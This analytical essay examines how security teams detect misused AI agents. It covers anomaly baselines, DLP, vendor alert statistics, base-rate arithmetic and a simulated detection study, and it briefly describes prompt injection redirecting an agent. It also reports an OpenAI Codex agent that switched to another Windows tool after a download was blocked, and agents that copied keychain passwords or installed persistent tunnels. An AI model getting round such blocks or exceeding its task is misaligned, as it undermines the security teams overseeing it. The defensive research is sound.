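An attacker can come closer to matching an authorised agent's behaviour without stealing a credential. *Attestation is All You Need* (2026), which proposes a security design for agents on high-performance computing clusters, considers prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that an agent will read. Only the agent's task changes. Its account, program and machine stay the same, so credential and permission checks still succeed. The paper argues that user-behaviour analytics struggle because the agent's actions remain broadly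 consistent with its role, and that data loss prevention (DLP) is poorly suited to the problem because sensitive data can be part of an otherwise legitimate prompt. Both claims are part of the paper's case for its own design, and neither comes from testing these kinds of products.

### Unusual, malicious and unauthorised

Unusual activity differs from its baseline, malicious activity is meant to do harm, and unauthorised activity is not allowed for the current task. These properties often occur together, which makes anomaly detection useful, but each can occur without the others.

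| Activity | Unusual? | Malicious? | Unauthorised? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent reads 4,000 files for the engineer's supplier search | Yes | No | No |
| The engineer opens 40 files on an ordinary day to pass them to a competitor | No | Yes | Yes |
| During the search, the agent opens a salary folder that the task does not require and the policy reserves for personnel staff | Perhaps | No | Yes |
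| A thief uses the engineer's password to read 4,000 files | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A volume baseline can fill in only the "Unusual?" column. It would treat the first and last rows alike and ignore the second.

In *Challenging the Anomaly Detection Paradigm*, Gates and Taylor (2006) similarly distinguished anomalous from malicious behaviour for network detectors. They defined anomalous behaviour as a deviation from baseline activity larger than the user chooses to allow. They declined to define malicious behaviour in general because it depends on each site's policy. A military site that bans peer-to-peer file sharing may treat any use of it as malicious, while a university may consider it normal. Malicious here means roughly what the table calls unauthorised. The same detector with the same settings could therefore have a high false-positive rate at one site and a low one at another.

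A policy can also be more detailed than the permissions that enforce it. *We Have Met the Enemy and He Is Us* (Bishop, Engle and colleagues, 2008) analyses insider threats by examining discrepancies between the layers in a hierarchy of policy abstractions. In the engineer's company, the intended policy might allow someone to search the archive for a supplier but not for material to use in a job application. The file server only checks the account, folder and action, and its log doesn't record the reason for the search.

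### What a log can prove about purpose

An auditor can sometimes infer purpose from actions. *On the Semantics of Purpose Requirements in Privacy Policies* (Tschantz, Datta and Wing, 2011) works out when this is possible. Its example is a physician who sends a patient's X-ray to his private practice for analysis. The privacy rule allows him to send it for treatment, but he might be doing so for profit.

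Their method treats an action as being for a purpose if it belongs to a plan that serves that purpose as well as possible, with no redundant steps. The auditor first builds a model of the available actions, their likely results and how well each result serves the purpose p. From the model, the auditor works out the set behv\*(p) of all behaviours that such a plan could produce. If log⁻¹(ℓ) is the set of behaviours that could have produced the log ℓ, the auditor has found a violation when the two sets do not overlap:

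log⁻¹(ℓ) ∩ behv\*(p) = ∅

In the example, the X-ray is enough for a diagnosis 90 per cent of the time. If the physician sends it to his practice anyway, he delays the diagnosis and his action fits no good plan for treatment, so he has broken the rule that allows access only for treatment. In the other 10 per cent of cases, a diagnosis requires the extra analysis, so sending the X-ray fits both treatment and profit, and the audit is inconclusive. An auditor can therefore use a log to prove that someone broke such a rule, but Tschantz and colleagues consider it practically impossible to prove that someone followed it. The reverse is true of a rule that forbids a purpose. If the log fits no plan for profit, the auditor knows that the physician obeyed a ban on acting for profit.

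The same reasoning can apply to the engineer's agent. Reading the project archive is consistent with both a supplier search and theft. Copying all 4,000 files to a private storage account would be hard to explain as part of the search, but the auditor can conclude this only by knowing the agent's task, which usually requires a separate record.

An agent's task at least exists in writing, because someone gave it as an instruction. *AgentSight* (2025) describes a gap between this natural-language intent and the low-level actions that an operating system records. The formal audit also assumes that the person under audit plans well, but an agent may open useless files because it searches badly, and a strict test for redundant steps would count that as a violation.

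### What an intruder may do differently

In practice, an intruder often wants something different from what the agent's user wants, and this can lead to different files, systems or destinations. The strength of such evidence depends on how much more often intruders produce a given record than authorised agents do:

likelihood ratio = P(record | intruder) / P(record | authorised agent)

If a behaviour is equally common in intruder sessions and authorised agent sessions, the ratio is 1 and the behaviour does not help to tell them apart. Suppose, using invented figures, that 40 per cent of intruder sessions and 10 per cent of authorised agent sessions open more than 1,000 files, a ratio of 4. A detector that flags all these sessions catches 40 per cent of intruder sessions but also flags one agent session in ten. Now suppose that 30 per cent of intruder sessions but only 0.1 per cent of agent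 sessions send data to a new destination, a ratio of 300. A detector that flags these sessions catches 30 per cent of intruder sessions and flags only one agent session in a thousand. A baseline can therefore be nearly useless for volume and still useful for destinations.

Canale includes such signals in a set of learned baselines for software accounts. These baselines flag a new outbound destination, a new reader of a dataset or an account's first connection to a service. A separate model learns the usual order of each account's events. He argues that only behaviour-based detection can reveal an attacker who has a valid login and works with ordinary tools. However, the definition he uses with Soulis counts a new destination as identity, so the signals that best answer the twin argument are partly outside behaviour in the strict sense.

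The clearest experimental evidence that purpose affects behaviour comes from people using somebody else's computer. In *Modeling User Search Behavior for Masquerade Detection*, Ben Salem and Stolfo gave some of 60 computer science students the task of searching a colleague's computer for information they could use for financial gain. Others had to finish an urgent project there because their own computer had failed, and the rest had no particular reason to use it. All had up to 15 minutes with the same collection of more than 100,000 files. The students looking for valuable information opened far more files on average than the other groups, and browsing folders made up a larger share of their actions.

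The researchers then trained a separate model on the normal activity of each of 18 other computer users. Each model used three features, measured over two-minute periods: files opened, use of search tools and the share of actions that involved browsing folders. These models flagged every period of malicious activity and 1.1 per cent of legitimate periods. Models based instead on which applications were running flagged 90.2 per cent of malicious periods but also 42.1 per cent of legitimate ones.

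This result may not carry over to agents. The successful models recognised intruders by their wide searches through unfamiliar files, and an authorised agent often searches the same way. The engineer's agent, which reads 800 files in two minutes, would probably trigger the alarm. The experiment also compared normal activity on the users' own computers with malicious activity on a laboratory computer, so differences between the machines may have made detection easier. Ben Salem and Stolfo did not study intruders who deliberately imitate the victim.

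*Leveraging large language models for SQL behavior-based database intrusion detection* (2025) points out that insiders can imitate a colleague's database use more easily than outsiders. *Explainable Adaptive Zero Trust Framework for AWS with Adversarial Robustness Evaluation* (2026) tested a system that scores departures from each user's baseline in Amazon's cloud. The system detected 92.0 per cent of credential-theft cases, in which the attacker had a foreign address, worked outside normal hours and acted faster than the user. An authorised agent that runs overnight in a foreign data centre could have all three features.

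Detection fell to 83.9 per cent when the attacker imitated the victim. This attacker had watched the victim's schedule for 72 hours, connected from the right country and kept to 80 per cent of the victim's average speed. All 45 misses occurred in the first seven days of a user's baseline. An agent account that exists for only one short job would never get past those seven days.

*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that in August 2025 an intruder used stolen tokens from Drift, an authorised AI chat agent, to export large volumes of customer data. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that the theft potentially affected more than 700 organisations. The tokens were valid, but the intruder left other evidence. Before exporting data, they ran queries to count the records of accounts, opportunities, users and cases. Investigators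 also published 20 network addresses, 18 of which were exit points of the anonymity network Tor, and client names such as "Salesforce-Multi-Org-Fetcher/1.0".

Of this evidence, the counting queries show behaviour and the addresses and client names show identity. Investigators assembled it after the theft, and the report does not show whether a learned baseline would have raised an alert in time. An intruder can set the client name to anything, so a more careful one could have copied the name Drift normally used.

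## How often do deployed systems flag legitimate agents?

Almost all published counts of alerts that AI agents cause in real companies come from security vendors. These counts show that legitimate agents do trigger detectors, but most of the alerts come from fixed endpoint rules rather than learned baselines, and DLP systems barely appear in the counts.

### How many alerts turn out to be false

The largest count comes from Intezer, a company that sells software for investigating alerts automatically. *When the Whole Company Adopts AI* (Fishbein, 2026) reviewed about 16.9 million alerts from companies' security operations centres and found that about 73,000 of them, or 0.43 per cent, were related to AI. Fishbein sorted these by the activity behind each alert. The approximate numbers below are calculated from the rounded totals.

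| Category | Share | Approximate number | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise: legitimate activity that triggered a rule older than AI agents | 94.1% | 68,700 | A coding agent starts a script on the developer's own computer, and a rule reports possible remote control |
| Unsafe use: a real exposure without an attacker | 5.8% | 4,200 | An agent copies every password in a Mac's keychain to a temporary file to read one token |
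| Real attack: a confirmed compromise or attacker operation | 0.02% | 15 | A phishing email imitates an invitation to advertise with Google's Gemini |

Not all of these alerts came from agents. The real attacks were phishing emails that used AI companies' names as bait, and none was caused by a customer's own agent. The genuine installer for Claude's desktop program caused some of the noise by triggering a rule called "Ransomware Operations detected" at several customers. Other alerts arose when employees connected ChatGPT to their work accounts. The share of noise among alerts from agents alone could therefore be higher or lower than 94.1 per cent.

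Fishbein does not explain who judged each alert or whether anyone checked a sample of the judgements. Intezer's automated platform had already handled the same alerts without human help and rated 79.8 per cent of them benign. At least 14.3 per cent of all the alerts, or about 10,400, were therefore ones that Fishbein classed as noise but the platform had rated suspicious or malicious.

The platform closed 81.7 per cent of the 73,000 alerts automatically, passed 5.4 per cent (about 3,900) to an analyst and flagged the rest for follow-up. A company without automated triage would have to examine far more alerts itself. The platform also closed slightly more alerts than it classified as benign, so at least 1,400 or so were closed without reaching an analyst despite a worse classification.

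One detection rule at one customer produced 55 per cent of all the "critical" verdicts. A developer's coding agent used a Windows program for unpacking files while setting up a shell environment, and the rule reported an intruder moving tools between machines. Fishbein does not break down the other results by customer, so it is unclear how many companies the 94.1 per cent describes.

For all but one of the detection rules that AI activity triggered most, between 77 and 99 per cent of alerts were benign. The exception, at 37 per cent, was a rule for ClickFix, a scam that persuades people to run a malicious command on their own computers. This rule fired on coding agents that developers had launched with an option that lets the agent act without asking for approval.

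Fishbein treats that option as both the main form of unsafe use and the largest single source of false positives. Every launch in the sample Fishbein examined was legitimate developer work. Whether such an alert belongs with the 94.1 per cent or the 5.8 per cent depends on how dangerous one thinks it is to run an agent without approval prompts. A company whose policy bans the option could reasonably count more of these alerts as correct.

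### How fast the number is growing

Fishbein reports that AI-related alerts rose by 685 per cent between February and June 2026, which is about 67 per cent a month, compounded. Fishbein describes this as growth in the number of alerts in one place and as growth in their share of all alerts in another. Both can be right only if the total number of alerts hardly changed.

The same post gives an 18-fold rise in six months but does not name the months. At 67 per cent a month, alerts would grow 13-fold in five months and 22-fold in six, so the two figures may describe the same trend over different periods. The 685 per cent figure is safer to use because Fishbein chose February to June as a period when reporting was stable across regions.

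Much of the rise could come from wider use of agents. Netskope, whose products inspect companies' web and cloud traffic, found that 75 per cent of the organisations it studied used Claude Code in mid-2026, up from less than 1 per cent a year earlier. If ten times as many developers run the same agent, the number of alerts can grow tenfold even if each agent is no more likely to trigger one.

Intezer has a commercial interest in rising alert volumes, because a company would most want its product when a few real threats are hidden among many false alarms. Its *Strengthen your security posture with AI SOC* offers automated investigation as an answer to the increase. Its *Alert fatigue is costing you* argues that companies cannot safely ignore minor alerts, since nearly 1 per cent of confirmed incidents began with alerts of low or informational severity.

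Some of Fishbein's findings don't help Intezer's sales. AI still accounts for less than one alert in 200, no customer's own agent caused a compromise, and the first recommendation is to correct old rules, which a company can do without buying anything. I trust the general finding that most of these alerts were harmless more than the exact percentage. The Hacker News' *When the Whole Company Adopts AI* (2026) has the same title and figures as the Intezer post, so it does not independently confirm the figures.

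### Which behaviour triggers the rules

Sophos' *When AI agents look like attackers* examines the rules involved more closely, using seven days of records from the company's Windows endpoint product in June 2026. Some of the product's rules block an action, while others silently record it. Sophos grouped the hits by category in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods, and counted the machines affected in each category.

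| Category | Blocking rules | Silent rules |
|---|---|---|
| Credential access (obtaining passwords or keys) | 56.2% | Below 11.1% |
| Execution (running an attacker's code) | 28.8% | 11.1% |
| Evasion (avoiding detection) | Below 4.1% | 38.5% |
| Command and control (directing a compromised machine) | Below 4.1% | 34.0% |

The credential rule that fires most often detects programs decrypting passwords and other data saved in a browser. One popular add-on for coding agents does this so that the agent can operate a browser. Sophos considers the example it gives almost certainly benign but still thinks the rule was right to fire, since password thieves do the same thing. But it has already narrowed a different rule, which is more than five years old. That rule detected commands formatted in a way that attackers used as a mild disguise, and agents now often format commands similarly.

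In another case, OpenAI's Codex agent tried to download a Python installer from the official Python website. It used a built-in Windows tool that attackers often use for downloads, and Sophos blocked it. The agent tried variations of the command over the next ten minutes, then switched to a different built-in tool, which another rule blocked. Sophos notes that such switching once distinguished a human attacker from a simple script. An agent may do it whenever a command fails, so one harmless download can generate a series of alerts. Such a series inflates a count of alerts, like Fishbein's, more than it does Sophos's count by machine.

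Some cases were less clear. In one, the Cursor coding tool ran a script that tried to place a second script in the Windows startup folder, where it would run each time the user logged in. The second script's name suggested a link with an ordinary application, but Sophos did not have its contents and could not confirm its purpose.

Sophos does not publish the number of machines behind its percentages. The smallest total that gives 56.2, 28.8 and 4.1 per cent for the three largest blocking categories is 73, with 41, 21 and 3 machines respectively. Many larger totals also fit, but the percentages do not rule out a very small sample. Sophos describes the data as a "first-pass, short signal dump" and says the shift in what its rules catch is not yet large.

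Sophos sells the product it describes and benefits from saying that existing protections work "exactly as designed". The individual cases are more useful than this claim because they include the commands and the rules that blocked them. They show that agents can trigger these rules during ordinary work, but not how often.

### When an investigation leaves the question open

Analysts may need days of records to make sense of an alert about an agent, and even those may not be enough. Elastic, another security vendor, describes a developer's Mac on which Claude Code was running with fewer approval prompts than usual. On 23 July 2026, commands run under the agent logged in to a web application through a temporary public address and retrieved spending figures. The session also opened a tunnel, which makes a program on a laptop reachable from the internet. It then installed background jobs that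 could keep the tunnel running after a restart and check it every minute.

An intruder might do all this to keep access to the machine, but a developer might do it to view a private dashboard remotely. Elastic's researchers found the case in two ways. One started with a domain's poor reputation, but the domain belonged to a free tunnel service that both developers and attackers use. The endpoint product had also been flagging tunnel and VPN software on the Mac since 20 July, but that software has ordinary uses too.

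Elastic left both explanations open but recommends treating the activity as serious, because even a well-meant tunnel can expose an internal application to outsiders. Fishbein made a similar judgement about an AI code editor that opened a tunnel with the user's own token, which Intezer counted as unsafe use.

One of the rules on the Mac recorded the programs that AI tools started, including routine version-control commands. Elastic uses that rule mainly for context on other alerts. Its hits rose sharply on 22 July, so a vendor that counted each hit as an alert would report far more alerts on agents than one that did not. The case comes from a search for suspicious activity, so it cannot show how common such ambiguity is.

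In its guide to investigating alerts, Microsoft uses the term "benign true positive" for an alert on suspicious activity that is not malicious, such as an authorised penetration test, in which hired specialists attack a system to find its weaknesses. The term fits an alert on an agent that decrypts browser passwords with permission, but an alert raised because a rule mistakes an installer for ransomware is an error.

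Fishbein's "noise" appears to include both kinds of alert. Both are false positives in the broad sense, because legitimate activity caused them. An engineer can correct the ransomware rule, but the password rule already detects what its designers intended, so the only way to silence it for the agent is to add an exception, which an attacker may be able to exploit.

### Why the counts do not give a false-positive rate

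Two different fractions are easy to confuse here:

share of alerts that are false = false alerts / all alerts

false-positive rate = legitimate sessions flagged / all legitimate sessions

Fishbein estimates the first for AI-related alerts. Calculating the second requires the total number of legitimate agent sessions, including those that triggered no alert, which neither Intezer nor Sophos publishes. Suppose that each of the 68,700 noise alerts came from a different agent session. The false-positive rate would be 6.9 per cent if the customers' agents ran one million legitimate sessions, and 0.07 per cent if they ran 100 million. Both totals are invented, but both are consistent with the published data.

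Fishbein also does not give the share of noise among the other 16.8 million alerts, so it is impossible to tell whether an alert about AI is more likely to be false than any other alert. Sophos did not sort its hits into harmless and malicious, so its data do not show the share of either.

Even a good false-positive rate for these rules would not apply to a learned baseline. The engineer's agent could trigger a volume baseline without using any command that a fixed rule looks for, while the Claude installer can trigger a ransomware rule without opening an unusual number of company files. Fishbein mentions alerts for a "first sign-in to a new application: OpenAI", which resemble the novelty test that many baselines use, but gives no separate count of them.

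A better count would also have to distinguish agents from the users whose logins they share. This is one reason Fishbein suggests running agents in an isolated environment.

### Data loss prevention and insider-risk alerts

No vendor or researcher appears to have published how often legitimate agents set off DLP or insider-risk alerts through bulk reads, mass downloads or uploads to AI services. The nearest figures come from Netskope, which analysed data from some of its customers between June 2025 and July 2026. It counts an upstream violation when a user or agent tries to send data to an AI service against company policy, and a downstream violation when an AI service returns data that the policy bars the user or agent from seeing.

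| Weekly figure per organisation | Median, a year earlier | Median, mid-2026 | Top quarter, mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upstream violations | 44 | 69 | About 300–400 |
| Downstream violations | 12 | 31 | 206 |
| Prompts sent to AI services | 1,498 | 4,731 | At least 19,292 |

These findings mainly concern violations of data policies, not departures from a learned baseline. They also count people and agents together and do not show how many alerts were mistaken. A correctly identified policy violation is unauthorised by definition, even if the user had good reasons.

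Prompts more than tripled in the year to mid-2026, which Netskope attributes mainly to agents, but upstream violations rose by only 57 per cent. Dividing median violations by median prompts gives a fall from about 2.9 upstream violations per 100 prompts to 1.5. This comparison is rough because the medians may come from different organisations. Agents might send less forbidden data per prompt than people do, or the policies might miss more of what agents send.

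Downstream violations grew faster, by a factor of about 2.6, but still more slowly than prompts. Netskope links the increase to the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect AI models to data sources and tools. SecurityBrief Asia reports that upstream violations made up 87.52 per cent of AI alerts in Netskope's data, and downstream violations 9.24 per cent. Data policies therefore account for nearly 97 per cent of the alerts, whereas they hardly feature in the endpoint studies. Netskope sells the kind of traffic inspection it recommends in response.

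Other large totals mostly concern people, and none counts authorised agents separately. In Netskope's earlier report on 2025, organisations averaged 223 violations a month from users sending sensitive data to generative AI applications. According to the same report, half of organisations had no enforceable data protection policies for those applications, so many uploads would have caused no alert. LayerX says that Verizon's 2026 breach report includes 858,440 DLP events involving generative AI tools. According to the National Law Review, the Verizon report ranks employees' use of unapproved AI third among the non-malicious insider actions detected. Sophos' *AI Security 2026* (2026) cites data from the security company Zscaler showing 410 million DLP violations linked to ChatGPT.

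Cyberhaven, which sells data loss prevention (DLP) software, surveyed 300 security leaders and reports that, by their own answers, 51 per cent of DLP alerts are false positives on average. That figure covers all DLP alerts, so the share for alerts about agents could be quite different.

Guidance for administrators suggests that the problem is familiar. Microsoft's *Establish Recurring Triage Process for AI DLP Alerts* warns of a "steady stream of alerts" from the Copilot assistant, agents and other AI applications. Microsoft's *Deploy and Configure IRM Alert Triage Agent* predicts that insider-risk alerts will increase in proportion to AI use. *Control 2.10*, a Copilot troubleshooting guide, describes investigators overwhelmed by insider-risk alerts about routine use, and lists overly sensitive thresholds as a possible cause. Its companion, *Control 2.9*, describes the same difficulty with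 a product that monitors cloud applications. None of these documents gives a rate, and routine Copilot use includes simple questions that involve no agent.

Bulk reading is the closest match to the engineer's case. Microsoft explains that AI services from other companies can read a user's files through Microsoft Graph, the interface that programs use to reach data in Microsoft 365. Some services fetch a file when they need it, while others copy files into their own index. The first copy of a large archive could look very much like a mass download and trigger an alert.

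Palo Alto Networks' *Microsoft 365 storage services exfiltration activity* (2026) describes a detector that monitors downloads through the same interface and raises low-severity alerts. It has a 30-day training period and tests activity over ten minutes, the time the engineer's agent took to read its 4,000 files. Elastic's *M365 OneDrive/SharePoint Excessive File Downloads* covers similar activity and advises analysts to check whether the user regularly downloads large batches for work, but an agent's user may have no such history.

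Microsoft also has a policy specifically for agents, described in *Insider risk management for risky agents*. It automatically covers agents on two of the company's platforms, Copilot Studio and Azure AI Foundry, and raises an alert when an agent's activity exceeds set thresholds. Publishing customers' results from such a policy, along with the number of agents covered, could supply the missing rates.

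Other cases may produce no alert to count. Palo Alto Networks' *Endpoint DLP for Data at Rest in the Age of Local AI* notes that security teams traditionally worried about files only when they left a device, whereas a local agent reads them in place. At one customer, Fishbein found a "sizeable cluster" of data-protection alerts about uploads to generative AI, but did not count them separately. Fishbein warns that endpoint tools can hardly detect such uploads, so a sample dominated by endpoint alerts will tend to underrepresent them.

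Surveys and vendors' anecdotes do not show how often deployed systems flag legitimate agents. Pogorelec (2026), in *Most companies count AI agents as insiders*, reports on a survey of 600 security chiefs by the vendor Trellix, in which insider risk from AI agents appeared at 95 per cent of companies. That figure comes from survey answers, not alert records. DTEX's *Detecting Claude Cowork Insider Threat Activity* tested simulated data transfers, which can show what a detector can notice but not how often it is wrong in normal use.

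DTEX's one published success also shows why a count of false positives would be hard to interpret. Digital IT News' *DTEX Launches AI Risk Management to Secure AI Agents* describes DTEX catching an agent that exposed sensitive data while staying within its intended workflow and permissions. An administrator who checked only the permissions might have dismissed that alert as false.

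## How well do baselines work when analysts can read only a few alerts?

The published counts give no false-positive rate for learned baselines on AI agents, but simple arithmetic shows how low that rate would have to be. Take a company with 10,000 accounts and one real attack every ten days. Its baseline detects 90 per cent of attacks and wrongly flags 1 per cent of accounts each day. On an average day, its analysts receive:

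false alerts = 10,000 × 0.01 = 100

true alerts = 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09

Only about one alert in 1,100 comes from a real attack, even though the baseline correctly classifies 99 per cent of innocent accounts. Catching more attacks would barely help, because even a detector that caught every attack would raise only one true alert every ten days.

Now the company adds 500 AI agents with their own accounts, and the baseline wrongly flags each one on 20 per cent of days. That adds 500 × 0.2 = 100 false alerts a day, which doubles the total, and only about one alert in 2,200 is real. The agents hold less than 5 per cent of the accounts but cause half of the false alerts. The 20 per cent is an assumption, but even at 2 per cent the agents would add ten false alerts a day, which may be all that a small team can examine.

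### The base-rate fallacy

Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, applied this reasoning to computer security. The fallacy is people's habit of overlooking how rare something is when they interpret a test for it. His example was a small site with a couple of dozen users, a million audit records a day and two intrusions a day, each affecting ten records. If I means that a record belongs to an intrusion and A means that it triggers an alarm, Bayes' theorem gives the share of alarms that are real:

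P(I | A) = P(I) P(A | I) / [P(I) P(A | I) + P(not I) P(A | not I)]

Here the probability of an intrusion, P(I), is 20 in a million. With perfect detection and a false-alarm rate of one in 100,000, about two thirds of alarms are real. With a more realistic detection rate of 70 per cent, 58 per cent are real. If the site has 100 false alarms a day, only about 2 per cent are real, because there are at most two real intrusions a day.

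Axelsson expected that by then nobody would care when the alarm went off, but he had no measurements of how operators behave and left the rate they would tolerate to later research. The arithmetic is more certain, but the result depends on what the detector tests. The company in the first example tests 10,000 accounts a day, not a million records, so it can tolerate a higher error rate per test. It could wrongly flag each account about once in 1,000 days and stay within ten false alerts a day, but only about once in 300 years if half of its alerts are to be real.

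One attack every ten days may also be too high an estimate. In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues analysed 115.6 million network alerts from a US supercomputing centre with more than 17,000 active users and a security team of nine. The centre suffered 11 successful attacks in about four years, or one every four or five months. It received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day. Of these, 0.01 per cent were connected with a successful attack, and at least another 27 per cent came from failed attacks.

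About half of the alerts, 49 per cent, were "benign triggers", the equivalent of Microsoft's benign true positives. *99% False Positives*, a study by Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, found that security practitioners also attributed most false positives to benign triggers. The alert about the engineer's 4,000 files is one of these. The supercomputing centre's alerts came from fixed network rules, not learned baselines, and its network is unusually open to outsiders, so an ordinary company may not see the same volume. Four of the 11 attacks left no network alert that could have revealed them, so a team can receive tens of thousands of alerts a day and still miss a break-in.

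### A simulated company

A baseline gives each alert a score, so analysts can start with the highest and stop when they run out of time. Its usefulness then depends on how many attacks they reach before they stop. Canale measured this in a simulated company, using an alert budget, which is the number of false positives a day that analysts have time to examine. He sorted each detector's alerts by score and counted the attacks found before false positives exceeded ten a day. Recall is the share of attacks found.

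The simulated company is modelled on Google's public descriptions of its infrastructure. It has 200 people with 343 devices, and 23 services running on 166 machines. Together they produce about 415,000 log events a day from 35 sources, including sign-ins, program launches, database queries and network traffic.

Canale inserted 26 types of attack. In one, an account appears in Zurich and then in São Paulo 40 minutes later. In another, a service reads a dataset at 10 to 30 times its usual volume. He also inserted legitimate activity that resembles an attack, such as nightly backups, emergency repairs by engineers, service launches and software installations. The simulator labels every attack event, so researchers can count missed attacks as well as false alarms. Companies can rarely count both in their own logs.

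The baselines apply the novelty and volume tests to 16 kinds of behaviour, such as when a person works and how much data a service reads. Each run of the main experiment covered 36 hours. The detectors learned during the first 12 hours, and Canale scored only the remaining 24. The main results are averages over ten runs.

| Detector | Attacks found | False positives a day | Attacks found within ten false positives a day |
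|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed signatures | 73% | 4,640 | 0% |
| Sequence model (order of events) | 58% | 14,000 | 4% |
| Learned baselines | 56% | 317 | 7% |
| Isolation Forest (a general outlier detector) | 36% | 270 | 3% |

The baselines found more than half of the attacks, but they also raised more than one false alert per employee per day. Within the budget of alerts that analysts could read, they found 7 per cent of the attacks, because alerts for attacks did not score higher than false alerts. Many alerts had the same score, and the 7 per cent depends on reading tied alerts in the order they arrived. In a stricter count that kept or dropped each group of tied alerts as a whole, the baselines found no attacks within the budget.

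One processor core could run the baselines on 473,000 events a second, and the simulated company produced about five a second, so computing power did not limit how well they worked.

Counting all their alerts, the baselines found 57 per cent of the attacks that misused people's accounts and 38 per cent of those involving non-human identities. This is weak evidence that software is harder to model than people, because much of the gap comes from missing log coverage. Three of the eight non-human attack types moved large volumes of data that appeared in only one log, and none of the original 16 kinds of behaviour covered those logs. If the attack types were about equally frequent, the baselines found roughly 60 per cent of the other non-human attacks, about the same as for people.

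The simulated services are programs such as mail servers, search systems and backup jobs, and their normal work follows patterns that the simulator sets. None of them is an AI agent, so the 38 per cent figure is weak evidence of how well a baseline would detect the misuse of an agent, and none of the 317 false positives came from an agent's legitimate work.

### Changes in the company, missing links and time of day

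The baselines' false positives rose by 24 per cent, from 317 to 393 a day, when Canale added a service launch, a reorganisation that moved people between teams, and a holiday. A reorganisation gives people new applications and a holiday reduces their activity, but neither is suspicious. A new model or harness can also abruptly change an agent's behaviour, as the earlier benchmark runs showed. A company that updates its agents every few weeks might often see similar increases in false positives, although the simulation did not test this.

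Incomplete records had a larger effect. Each simulated event normally includes identifiers that link it to a person, device, program or task. When Canale deleted each identifier with a probability of 30 per cent, the baselines' false positives rose from 318 to 512 a day. An entity whose records are split has a shorter history under each name, so more of its ordinary activity looks new. An agent could cause a similar problem if its log entries did not identify the person it was working for.

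False positives also grew with the company. With ten times the people and traffic, the baselines raised about 2,700 a day. More agents could increase traffic without more staff, and the number of analysts would probably not grow to match.

A better baseline can fix some failures, though. The attacks that appeared in a single log included exports of whole database tables, full scans of another kind of database, and sudden increases in the data copied between sites. There were 39 such cases in the ten runs, and no detector within the alert budget found any. Canale then added baselines that compared each volume with the account's usual volume at that hour. With these, the best complete system found 29 of the 39, and its false positives fell from 18.6 to 17.4 a day.

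The hour matters because of the backups. Suppose that copying between two sites normally runs at 10 gigabytes an hour, but at 300 during three and a half hours of nightly backups. The test uses natural logarithms, which over the whole day have a mean of about 2.8 and a standard deviation of about 1.2. If a thief copies data in the afternoon and raises the rate to 60 gigabytes an hour, the z-score is:

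z = (ln 60 − 2.8) / 1.2 ≈ 1.1

That would not trigger an alert. If the baseline uses only afternoon hours, when the logarithm averages 2.3 with a standard deviation of, say, 0.2, the z-score is about 9. In the simulation, baselines that ignored the hour found only 2 of the 14 increases in copying between sites, and all ten of their false alerts fell during the backups. Hourly baselines found 7 of the increases.

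Canale wrote these baselines after he had seen which attacks the system missed, so the 29 cases test whether the baselines fix known misses, not how well they would handle attacks he hadn't anticipated. The fix also relies on backups running at a fixed time. An hourly baseline might work for an agent that compiles a report every morning, but it would be less useful for the engineer's agent, which has no fixed schedule.

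### Adding exceptions

An analyst who has dismissed the same alert about the same backup account for a week will usually add an exception, a setting that stops a detector from alerting on a named account, program or pattern. Canale imitated this practice with a set of fixed rules that could also look up facts such as who was on call. During the 12-hour learning period, his system recorded which rules fired on which entities because of harmless activity and silenced alerts from those combinations.

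The rules had raised 4,310 false positives a day and found nothing within the budget. With the exceptions, they raised 62 a day and found 52 per cent of attacks within the budget. Their total recall fell from 69 to 60 per cent, because the exceptions also hid some attacks. (What an attacker can do with such exceptions in a real company is a separate matter.)

The rules therefore did far better within the budget than the learned baselines, but the comparison is not quite fair because only the rules had exceptions. The exceptions were also created in a simulation, where harmless activity could be identified with certainty. A company that creates exceptions from its own alerts may silence a rule that an intruder already in its systems is triggering.

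### Combining weak signals

Fusion is another way to reduce false alerts. The system treats each rule match or unusual value as a weak signal, adds the signals up for each person, device or service, and alerts only when they reach a certain level. Each entity has a risk r between 0 and 1. A new signal with weight w changes it to:

r ← 1 − (1 − r)(1 − w)

This formula, called noisy-OR, treats the signals as independent reasons for suspicion. If an account has no risk and receives a signal with a weight of 0.5, its risk becomes 0.5. A second signal with a weight of 0.45 raises it to 1 − 0.5 × 0.55 = 0.725. The system alerts when the risk reaches 0.7 and the account has either at least two different signals or one signal with a weight of 0.5 or more, so this account triggers an alert. Risk halves every six hours, so if the second signal had arrived six hours later, the risk would have reached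 only 0.59.

This alone did not help much. Fusion that took little account of how often each rule fired found 10 per cent of attacks within the budget. The improvement came from a stronger discount for frequent rules:

w = s / (1 + f / 10)

where s is the signal's original score and f the number of times a day that the rule fires. With this weighting, fusion found 49 per cent of attacks within the budget. Canale then combined it with the exceptions, and with a graph that links each person to their devices, sessions and programs. In the graph version, a signal about a laptop adds 40 per cent of its weight to the laptop's owner.

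| System | Attacks found | False positives a day | Attacks found within ten false positives a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules with exceptions | 60% | 62 | 52% |
| Fusion weighted by rarity | 62% | 30 | 49% |
| The same, with exceptions | 63% | 11 | 63% |
| Graph fusion, with exceptions | 71% | 19 | 71% |

The graph helped mainly with attacks that crossed several systems, such as one that began with a request for emergency access and continued on a production server. Within the budget, recall on those attacks was 81 per cent with the graph's links and 62 per cent without them. For attacks confined to one part of the company, the links raised recall only from 63 to 66 per cent.

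The number of false positives also depended on how quickly older signals lost weight. Rarity-weighted fusion produced 9.7 false positives a day when risk halved every hour, but 120 when it halved every 24 hours, because harmless oddities accumulated faster than evidence of attacks.

Canale could find the cut-off used for these recall figures only because he knew which alerts were false. He therefore also set cut-offs on three runs and tested them on seven others. Graph fusion with exceptions still found 71 per cent, but it averaged 10.9 false positives a day and exceeded ten in three of the seven runs. The rules with exceptions dropped to 43 per cent, partly because many of their alerts had the same score.

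Counting alerts also understates the analysts' work. Graph fusion created an average of 4.3 case files for each attack it detected, because it raised alerts on several of the people and machines involved. Each file held the alerts for one person or machine over 24 hours. If analysts read only the ten highest-scored files each day, they would find 46 per cent of attacks with graph fusion, 25 per cent with tuned rules and 4 per cent with the baselines alone.

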